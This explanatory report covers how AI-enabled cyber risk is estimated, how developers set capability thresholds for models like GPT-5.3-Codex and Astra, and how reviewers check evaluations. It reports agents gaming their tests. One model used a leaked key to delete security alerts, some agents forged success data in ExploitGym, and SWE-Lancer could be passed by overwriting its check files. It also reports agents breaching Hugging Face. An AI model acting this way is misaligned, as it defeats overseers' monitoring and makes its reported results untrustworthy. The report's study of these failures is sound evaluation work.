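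The experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. This was partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as they might if they respected the others' opinions. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts seem to have been much too sure of unusual views, or too unsure of common ones.

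Repeating the study for all nine scenarios would have taken far more expert time, so the team tried having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer instead, as five different specialists such as a network defender and a malware analyst. They compared its estimates with the human estimates for the one scenario that both had covered.

The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70 per cent lower, their estimate of harm would be about 1/37 of the human one (0.3³). In the actual comparison, the increase in total risk that the human experts expected could be more than ten times the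 increase that the simulated experts expected.

The simulated experts also sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve harder tasks, illogically, since they were told that it could solve all the easier ones too. Their answers varied less than people's did, perhaps because all five were the same language model. One human expert checked their answers for implausible values, but eight of the nine scenarios have no independent human estimates of uplift.

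### What the calculation produced

The team combined the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling. In each run, the computer randomly picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. After 100,000 runs, the results show how widely the estimates of harm vary. Because each run uses only one expert's ranges, it doesn't mix the opinions of an expert who expects AI to help a great deal with those of one who doesn't.

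For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely values were as follows.

| Factor | Baseline | With AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running their own code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
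| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

If we multiply these values as in the baseline and leave the other four steps unchanged, the estimated yearly harm rises from $102 million to roughly $250 million with the AI of October 2025, and to more than $550 million with the stronger AI. Each factor changes only modestly, as in the invented example.

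This simple multiplication is only a rough guide because it ignores the width of the ranges. It gives about a 10 per cent chance of success with the AI of October 2025, but the most likely value in SaferAI's sampling was 1.6 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.4 to 15 per cent. When nine steps have wide ranges, most runs include at least one low value, which is enough to make the product small.

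The baseline estimate of harm, $102 million, is not directly comparable with the estimates for AI, because it came from multiplying best guesses and they came from sampling. The sampled estimate with the AI of October 2025 peaks at $103 million, but its closeness to the baseline does not show that AI made no difference. The sampled estimates can be compared with each other, and the peak almost doubles to $196 million with the stronger AI. The 90 per cent ranges are very wide, running from $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI of October 2025 and from $30 million to $2.9 billion with the stronger AI.

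The AI of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for phishing and business email fraud by amateurs. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. One possible reason, according to the simulated experts, is that unreliable AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down.

The falls may also come from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose average is

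(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity ranges from 2 to 48, with a most likely value of 10 and an average of 15. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to 6 to 14, the average drops to 10. Expected harm then falls by a third, although nobody has said that AI makes the attack less likely or less damaging. The team found that its simulated experts often narrowed the ranges this way, so the two falls are poor evidence that AI was making anyone safer.

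No single factor explained most of the increase in all nine scenarios, though attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The paired scenarios for small and large targets gave mixed results. For ransomware, the number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

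SaferAI describes its numbers as illustrative, not as a forecast, and does not recommend using the exact values for decisions. It considers the results more suitable for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. That is reasonable where human experts agree on the direction of a change, but harder to accept for a ranking of the nine scenarios, because a simulated expert's tendency to give narrow ranges can change the order. The strongest reason to publish the numbers is that they let other people see exactly where they disagree, such as on whether an affiliate is a person or a group.

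### When attackers and defenders react

The formula multiplies four numbers as if they were independent, but critics have objected that attackers respond to profit. Suppose a successful attack in the invented example earns the attackers $200,000, and newcomers would have to spend $12,000 on each attempt. At a 5 per cent chance of success, an attempt earns $10,000 on average, so newcomers stay away. At 8 per cent, it earns $16,000, and they profit by $4,000 per attempt. The number of attackers might then rise from 100 to 500, instead of to 120, before a shortage of suitable victims or a police response stopped the growth. An expert who considered each factor separately could easily miss this effect.

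Defenders also respond to AI. If companies in the same example spent more on security and cut the attackers' chance of success from 8 to 4 per cent, the expected harm with AI would be $79.2 million, or 1.6 times the baseline instead of 3.17 times. SaferAI left out new defences because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for the first year or two, but leaving out new defences makes the results less reliable the further ahead they project.

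Factors can also be linked when nobody is reacting to anything. Suppose half of the 100 attackers make 2 attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and the other half make 18 attempts, each with a 9 per cent chance. The averages are still 10 attempts and 5 per cent, but the expected number of successes is 82 a year, rather than the 50 found by multiplying the averages, because the more skilled attackers also make more attempts. Sampling from one expert at a time doesn't fix this, because it links an expert's estimates to each other rather than linking each attacker's number of attempts to their chance of success.

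The team accepts that the risk model's fixed structure is a serious weakness. The team could link the factors with copulas, mathematical functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. But experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and the team isn't sure the benefit would outweigh the errors in those estimates.

Critics have also asked why SaferAI doesn't simply describe a new AI system to experts and ask how much damage it will do. Experts who answer that question can allow for profit-seeking attackers, better defences, government action and anything else they think matters, whereas multiplying narrow estimates may leave out the most important factors.

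The team replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to answer, and that some older research on expert judgement supports breaking a question into parts. With a broad question, each expert may imagine a different attack. A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know before spending money.

One critic wasn't persuaded that easier agreement was an advantage, arguing that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree about how to combine the answers. The critic said the team would hide that disagreement by choosing the formula for them. The team replied that some disagreement about totals comes from people picturing different scenarios. It conceded that this variety might be useful and that it had not tested the two approaches against each other.

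The critics have the stronger argument about total harm, because the effects they describe can change the total severalfold, but the team's approach is better for diagnosis. There is little reason to choose only one approach, and the team hopes to use direct estimates to check its detailed ones. Halstead and Righetti did something similar for computer worms when they compared their own calculation with respondents' direct estimates of the damage.

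The formula also assumes that attackers always have complete access to the AI. To relax this assumption, SaferAI suggested multiplying the result by the chance that they do. That factor should apply only to the harm AI adds, because attackers without access would still carry out attacks. In the invented example, a 50 per cent chance of access would give $50 million of harm without AI plus half of the $108.4 million that AI adds, or $104.2 million.

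Harm is even harder to estimate for attacks that nobody carries out today. If no amateurs attack industrial plants, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Averages can also obscure rare disasters. Fifty losses of $1 million each year and a one in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $50 billion both have an expected harm of $50 million a year, but a government would prepare for them very differently. SaferAI's team suggested estimating extreme losses separately, and noted that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

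### How much cybercrime costs already

A multiplier is useful only if we know roughly how much damage it applies to. Estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, and some come from security companies that benefit from frightening figures. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviewed 27 of these estimates and then produced its own.

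GovAI used surveys of people and businesses about their losses, because many victims never report the crime. It took the figures for businesses from a British government survey and those for individuals from an American academic survey, then scaled both up to the whole world. It estimated the cost of defence from global spending on cybersecurity.

| Type of cost | Yearly estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct losses of individuals | $200 billion |
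| Direct losses and response costs of businesses | $200 billion |
| Additional spending on defence | $100 billion |
| Total | $500 billion (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) |

Asking victims is probably the best available method, but scaling up from two rich countries assumes that losses elsewhere follow the size of the economy. The total also leaves out stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations and harm to national security, so it can't serve as a baseline for SaferAI's espionage scenario. The study has not gone through formal peer review.

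GovAI points out that if cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20 per cent increase would add $100 billion, enough to reach the level of damage at which some AI companies say they would take further precautions. Better versions of existing attacks could alone cause such an increase. But the percentage needed to add $100 billion depends heavily on the baseline, ranging from 10 per cent at the top of the baseline's confidence interval to 100 per cent at the bottom.

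The same uncertainty makes it hard to check a forecast afterwards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argued that numbers make a risk model easier to correct. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show nothing like it, people know that something is wrong with it. But GovAI found that the data on total cybercrime are too incomplete to directly reveal gradual increases due to AI. Cybercrime is under-reported, its definitions change, and different sources measure different things.

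SaferAI's ransomware scenario would be almost impossible to check against the $500 billion total. If its baseline of $102 million rose tenfold, the extra harm would be about $0.9 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of that total. The rise would be easier to see in ransom payments. The scenario accounts for about $21 million of these a year, so a tenfold rise would add about $190 million to the $813 million that Chainalysis counted for 2024, an increase of nearly a quarter. Even that might be hard to notice, since the average ransom payment halved in a single year in one survey that SaferAI used.

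GovAI also suggests looking for earlier signs, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in how many people fraud operations hire. Before losses become visible, these signs could show that attackers are adopting AI. They would help analysts correct the number of attackers and attempts in a risk model, but would be of little help in estimating the damage per attack.

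## How threat models become capability thresholds

Developers use capability thresholds to turn a threat model into a rule, because an estimate like SaferAI's, which runs from tens of millions to billions of dollars a year, isn't enough to decide whether to release a finished model. For the attack on the engineering firm, a developer might decide to add strong safeguards to any model that gains administrator control of a similar network in half of its attempts.

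The rule is short because it leaves out most of the threat model, including the criminals, the ransom and the firm's backups. If firms like this one start monitoring their networks at night, the rule will still call for the same precautions even though the risk has fallen.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company turns a threat model into a rule. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must be measurable. The harm must be one that was not possible with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI then describes the dangerous ability in words, chooses tests that approximate it and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have it. Because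 the tests are approximate, a model can pass them all without having the ability, and a model that has the ability may not cause the harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores and other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

### What the thresholds assume

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

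*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a UC Berkeley white paper, compared these with other companies' thresholds as of January 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold was enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

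| Threshold | Attacker | Target | Autonomy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Reasonably hardened targets, or software with useful flaws | Automates whole operations, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
| OpenAI, Critical | Someone acting alone | Many hardened, critical systems | No human intervention, or only a broad goal | Catastrophe, for example through military or industrial systems |
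| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Not stated | Not stated | Not required | Severe additional harm, on average |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Either helps people or automates the attack | Destructive attacks, with no amount given |

Google DeepMind's wording is closest to what people care about, but no test can measure expected harm directly. Applying the threshold would require a risk model like SaferAI's, which is uncertain. OpenAI's thresholds are easier to test but less directly tied to harm.

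None of the four sets a minimum success rate or a maximum cost for the AI. It's unclear whether the engineering firm, which keeps most of its software up to date but has nobody monitoring it at night, would count as reasonably hardened. OpenAI's is clearer about the amount of harm. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, that much damage in a single year would be at least 40 per cent of GovAI's estimate for all cybercrime.

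Other companies have tried to be more exact. According to Jackson and colleagues, the AI developer Magic based its threshold partly on a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker pays to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. A number like this is easier to test, but it can be set at the wrong level. In the earlier example based on Carlini and colleagues' formula, attacking an obscure program cost $50,000 and earned $10,000. A fivefold cut would let that attack break even, so a tenfold threshold would come too late. OpenAI's 2023 draft also included a number, a doubling of operators' speed on key tasks, but the company later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

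### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, December 2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity capability. Its models' scores on one capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High.

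OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill with a test and a "canary threshold", a score meant as a warning. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three thresholds.

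The margin was small on one of the tests, CVE-Bench, which measured consistency by having a model attack flawed web applications. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for a High rating. That model scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three successes in 102 runs, which could easily be due to chance.

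The improvement on OpenAI's own cyber range was clearer, with 12 of 15 scenarios solved instead of 8. But OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if at least one of 16 attempts worked. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten would be credited with solving the scenario 81 per cent of the time, so the results are better evidence of what the model can do than of how reliably it does it.

One of the three failures is debatable. In a scenario about evading security software, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, then found a key that the testers had left in a log by mistake and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model then failed. But real companies also leave keys in logs, and OpenAI called the behaviour realistic.

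In tests by Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68 per cent for its predecessor. Its success rates were about the same as its predecessor's for finding and exploiting flaws (72 per cent, compared with 75) and for evasion (53 per cent, compared with 52). It solved none of the longer scenarios that required planning over several stages.

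OpenAI acknowledged that excelling on its three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because its cyber range had no defenders who could interrupt an attack. It claimed only that it could not rule out High. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

The threat model behind the decision also does not fully match the threshold. The system card focuses on long, coordinated campaigns and classifies phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse. The framework, however, justifies the High threshold by the danger that AI will greatly increase the volume of existing attacks. An attack on an engineering firm is conventional crime when considered alone, but it is also the kind of attack that would add to this danger if thousands of groups each carried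 out more of them.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. Under its framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" at this level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting. The company now monitored all use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that this added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The Hugging Face breach was also a reason for the two-week pause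 in some training, so we can't attribute the pause to the threshold alone.

OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't yet apply, because failing to rule out an ability is different from finding it. But in February it had applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule out the relevant ability.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) resolved the question on 1 September by declaring that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Its training data might have contained the answers, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it built a complete attack on a hardened browser, which let it run commands on the computer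 itself, and another attack that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in February. It still falls short of the framework's wording, because one browser and one operating system are not "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the announcement doesn't say how much the experts helped. OpenAI's plain-language summary replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy. The designation is also hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets, though OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened".

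In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The model had also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI gave the model only to vetted customers.

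According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical designation, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. Under the framework, OpenAI may release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the decision depended on the safeguards instead of the model's abilities. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick independently has an 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tries ten has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one past the model. The attacker would still have to get past separate filters and account monitoring. *Path to Astra* describes these layers but gives no general standard that would let an outsider check whether they are enough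 for a Critical model.

### Who has to prove what

Developers normally treat a model as below a threshold until tests show otherwise. A developer that acts because it "cannot rule out" an ability reverses this default, so tests must show that the model is below the threshold. That is hard to show, and OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

OpenAI could honestly say "cannot rule out" across a wide range of probabilities. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance, before testing, that GPT-5.3-Codex had High abilities, and that any model with those abilities passes all three tests. Passing raises that chance to 33 per cent if half of the models without those abilities would also pass, and to 71 per cent if only one in ten would.

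Safeguards can be justified even when a model is unlikely to have the capability they guard against. If they cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model has the capability, they are worth having whenever the chance that it does exceeds 5 per cent. Safeguards also take time to build (OpenAI described its February safeguards as the result of months of work), so a developer that waits for proof of the capability may have to choose between a long delay and a release without protection.

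One objection to precaution is that it obstructs legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including work on cyber defence. Hindering defenders also weakens security. OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber, along with proposed fixes, and a blocked defender might never have made such discoveries. A second objection is that the standard may end up covering every new model. Once models get full marks on every available test, nobody can rule out the ability in any later model, and users can no longer learn from the label how one release differs from the next.

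Both sides have a point, and which one should prevail depends on the cost of the response. If halting development costs $5 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm, it is worth doing only when the chance of that harm exceeds 50 per cent. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a good enough reason to monitor a model and limit access to it, but a weak reason to stop all work. OpenAI's partial pause in August fits this reasoning better than the rule in its framework does. The pause would have been easier to trust if OpenAI had written down its graded response beforehand, because a company that decides how far to pause after seeing the results can be swayed by what each option will cost it.

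### Early-warning lines

A threshold can include a warning stage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) sets a yellow line for early warnings and a red line for intolerable outcomes. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it should strengthen safeguards and control access. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, release or both.

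The laboratory assessed 18 models from several companies, all available by July 2025. It tested their cyber capabilities with capture-the-flag tasks and an exercise in which the model had to analyse a flaw and then produce a working exploit. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. The laboratory was more cautious about biological and chemical risks, writing that it could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line there. The cyber finding covers models more than a year older than Astra, so the useful part today is the yellow line itself. It gives a developer a planned response while the evidence is still unclear, which OpenAI had to improvise in August.

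A threshold based on a test score is simple to apply, but luck affects whether a model reaches it. If a developer sets the threshold at 20 of 40 tasks, a model with a 45 per cent chance of solving each task will reach it nearly one time in three.

### Thresholds stated as probabilities

Jackson and colleagues object to such cut-offs in general, because a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous. They want thresholds expressed as the likelihoods of various outcomes, as in risk management in other fields.

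They also criticise the vague words "meaningful", "significant" and "reasonably", which leave a company free to decide what its own threshold means. That meaning can drift as models improve, especially if the company measures each new model against what is already available, as many do. If each of ten successive models makes attackers 10 per cent more productive than the last, none of them adds much, but together they make attackers about 2.6 times as productive. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by using 2021 tools as its baseline. Another clause in its framework brings some of the problem back by allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

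Another complaint is that many thresholds don't make clear whether they apply to the model alone or to a particular attacker using the model. A test run without an expert may then understate what an expert could do with it.

In their white paper, Jackson and colleagues are less convincing when they accuse companies of concentrating on new and unlikely threats. Their example is Meta's scenario in which an AI takes over a fully patched, well-protected company network without help. By December 2026, two models had come close to doing this in AISI's Zero Energy simulation. Jackson and colleagues are right that an increase in ordinary attacks may do great harm sooner, but OpenAI's High threshold already covers such an increase.

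Their remedy is the Bayesian network, the kind of diagram SaferAI used for its risk model. It is useful for thresholds mainly because it can combine conflicting evidence. In the invented case, passing OpenAI's three tests raised the chance of High abilities from 20 to 33 per cent. The model then solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios. If a model with High abilities would fail them all 20 per cent of the time, and one without them 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 11 per cent. This assumes that the two sets of tests are independent once we know whether the model has High abilities. If both depend on the same planning skill, the network needs another arrow to represent that link, and somebody has to estimate its strength.

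Jackson and colleagues apply the approach to phishing. They consider attackers' use of AI for more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, as well as countermeasures that use AI. A hypothetical example shows why the network should include both. If criminals send a million messages, filters stop 90 per cent and 1 per cent of the remaining recipients respond, there are 1,000 victims. If AI doubles the response rate but also helps filters stop 96 per cent, there are 800. A threshold based only on how persuasive the messages are would trigger precautions even though the number of victims had fallen.

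To guide a real decision, a phishing network would need response rates from trials that compare messages written with and without AI, and figures for how many messages get through filters before and after defenders adopt AI. It would also need the number of criminals who use such tools, the losses per victim, and evidence that a new model's test scores predict at least one of these quantities. Without that evidence, the network could describe phishing in general but couldn't show whether a given model is safe to release.

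Even with all of this data, a developer would still have to set the amount of additional harm it considers intolerable and the chance of that harm it will accept. It might, for instance, add safeguards whenever a model has more than a 5 per cent chance of adding $1 billion a year to phishing losses. Those choices depend on whose losses count and who pays for the precautions, and Jackson and colleagues do not settle them.

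## How outside reviewers test an assessment

A developer that sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges its own safeguards can make a mistake at any stage without noticing. Outside reviewers may catch the mistake, but only if they can see the work that contains it.

### Kinds of review

| Kind of review | What the reviewer usually has | Errors it can reveal | Errors it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
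| Peer review for a journal or conference | The paper, and sometimes the code | Weak reasoning, missing comparisons, claims that go beyond the results | Mistakes in runs that the paper doesn't show |
| Invited expert comment | A draft or a design | Unrealistic assumptions about attackers or defences | Mistakes that somebody makes later |
| Independent replication | The published method and the reviewer's own runs | Results that depended on luck, one set of tools or one version of a model | A flaw in the method that both teams used |
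| Third-party testing | The model itself, often before release | Weak elicitation or selective reporting by the developer | Problems in models that the tester never receives |
| Public criticism | Whatever is public | Anything that some reader happens to know about | Anything that only private records would show |

In peer review, an editor or committee can refuse to publish a paper until its authors have answered the reviewers. Authors who invite comments themselves choose the experts and can ignore their advice, although those experts may know the subject better than peer reviewers. Reviewing a design also can't reveal mistakes made when building it. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of AISI's Zero Energy range, yet the finished network had a wrongly configured router.

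Public critics can challenge an assessment without special access. Rohlf challenged the GPT-4 study using only public links, but he couldn't determine whether the agent had copied published attacks because he didn't have the records of its runs.

GovAI says its technical reports, including the one estimating that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, receive extensive feedback but no formal peer review. Readers therefore don't know who commented, what they objected to or whether the authors changed anything. This matters because AI developers may use the figure to set their thresholds. GovAI explains its choice of surveys, so anyone can judge it, but no editor had to make sure that, for instance, a survey statistician checked the extrapolation from two rich countries to the whole world. The estimate could still be right, and peer-reviewed papers can have serious flaws too.

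### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer can start by asking whether the test matches the scenario. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues propose that an agent should be able to solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the testers want to measure. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, doesn't meet this standard. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. If every target counts equally, an agent that uses only the intended flaws can't score above 60 to 70 per cent, however skilled it is, so a reviewer should be suspicious of a score of 90 per cent.

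Reviewers also need something to compare a score with, and one option is the score of a program that does nothing. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes some airline tasks that are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes these if it changes nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that a program that returned empty answers scored 38 per cent, ahead of an agent that used GPT-4o. For a cyberattack, a reviewer would want results from an ordinary scanning tool and from a skilled person. AISI reported neither for Zero Energy, so we don't know how long a good human attacker would have needed.

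Next, the reviewer needs to know how many runs the testers started, why they excluded any from the results, and how many tries the agent had at each task. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, it counted a cyber-range scenario as solved if any of 16 attempts worked, so a solved scenario is weak evidence that the agent can solve it reliably.

Reviewers can also check whether an agent could fool the scorer. In ExploitGym, agents prove their success by submitting hidden data. METR found that agents had worked out how to generate this data without attacking the target. Many thought they couldn't use it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the cheat would have worked.

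Testers can look for these weaknesses by trying to cheat before the real runs begin. They can also check which tasks an agent solves, because Zhu and colleagues warn that success only on difficult tasks may be a sign of a shortcut. The Codex results that SaferAI used for its risk model look a little like this, since most of the BountyBench tasks Codex solved were hard. The cause may just be a poor difficulty ranking, but a reviewer should examine those successes first.

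A test on an undefended network can't support a claim about organisations that have defenders. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre made this point about Zero Energy when he warned against reading it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. If a test includes defenders, the reviewer should ask what they were allowed to do, because being able to disconnect a machine is very different from only being able to watch.

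Finally, reviewers check whether the conclusions go beyond the conditions tested. AISI was careful about this when it described the range itself, but its announcement also made the broader claim, quoted in The Jakarta Post, that there is "currently no evidence to suggest" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down. Zero Energy provides little evidence about that, since one model never solved it and two later ones always did. AISI has other tests behind the statement and may well be right, but a lack of evidence for a slowdown isn't evidence that progress will continue at the same speed.

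### What such checks have found

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers for nine pitfalls. These were the papers on language models and security that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen researchers did the checking. Two of them read each paper without seeing each other's verdicts, then discussed their differences. A group of ten settled the hardest cases.

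Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers' authors discussed only 15.7 per cent of the cases. The team also ran experiments to see how much some pitfalls matter.

| Pitfall | Papers affected, including partial and likely cases | An effect the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Not saying exactly which version of a model was used | 86% | Attacks extracted a secret from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 4.6% of attempts and from another in 16.1% |
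| Testing a model on data it may have seen in training | 65% | Putting 20% of the test data into the training data raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11 |
| Cutting off input that is too long for the model | 33% | About 49% of the flawed functions were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real flaws that a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A gain of 0.1 could easily make a new method look better than an old one when it isn't.

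A peer reviewer could have caught the most common pitfall by asking which version of the model was used. None of the affected papers discussed this pitfall. The second most common is much harder to catch, because only the developer knows what is in a commercial model's training data. More than half of the cases Evertz and colleagues counted for this second pitfall were "likely" ones, in which the test data had been public before the model's training ended.

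A pitfall doesn't make a paper's conclusion wrong, and some are unavoidable. The study also had no comparison group of unreviewed papers, so we can't tell from it how many errors peer review removed. Evertz and colleagues reported the share of papers affected by leaked test data inconsistently, as 65 per cent in one place and 57 per cent in another. They counted 47 papers out of 72, which is 65 per cent.

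Zhu and colleagues checked the benchmarks used to test AI agents. They collected 17 that leading developers used or that had won awards, and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from known problems and their own experience. They then applied it to ten of the benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. One of the ten was Cybench, which SaferAI's risk model partly relies on.

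Some errors raised scores and others lowered them. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could score 100 per cent without solving anything, by overwriting the files used to check its work. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, changes to websites since the benchmark's release lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Most of the ten benchmarks were unrelated to security, so seven in ten is not a reliable estimate for private cyber tests.

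The correction to CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on web applications that OpenAI later used in its decision about GPT-5.3-Codex, dealt with two flaws. For one type of attack on a database, the scorer looked for a certain command in the database's log but didn't check that the database had carried it out. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated agents' results by 32.5 percentage points. For another type of attack, the team became suspicious because agents passed every time in trial runs. The agents could contact a forbidden server directly, although the task was to make the web application contact it. Closing that shortcut reduced success rates by 10 per cent.

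OpenAI's two models scored only three points apart on CVE-Bench, so an error of this size could matter far more than the gap between them. The benchmark was corrected in July 2025, before OpenAI's test, and the company may well have used the repaired version, but a reviewer of the decision would still have to ask whether it did.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Reviewers can check a benchmark with its code and some time, but METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's private records to check what the company's agents had done in July 2026. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them under a contract with METR. The two organisations published their joint report on 26 August, METR on its own site and Redwood under the title *Brief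 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

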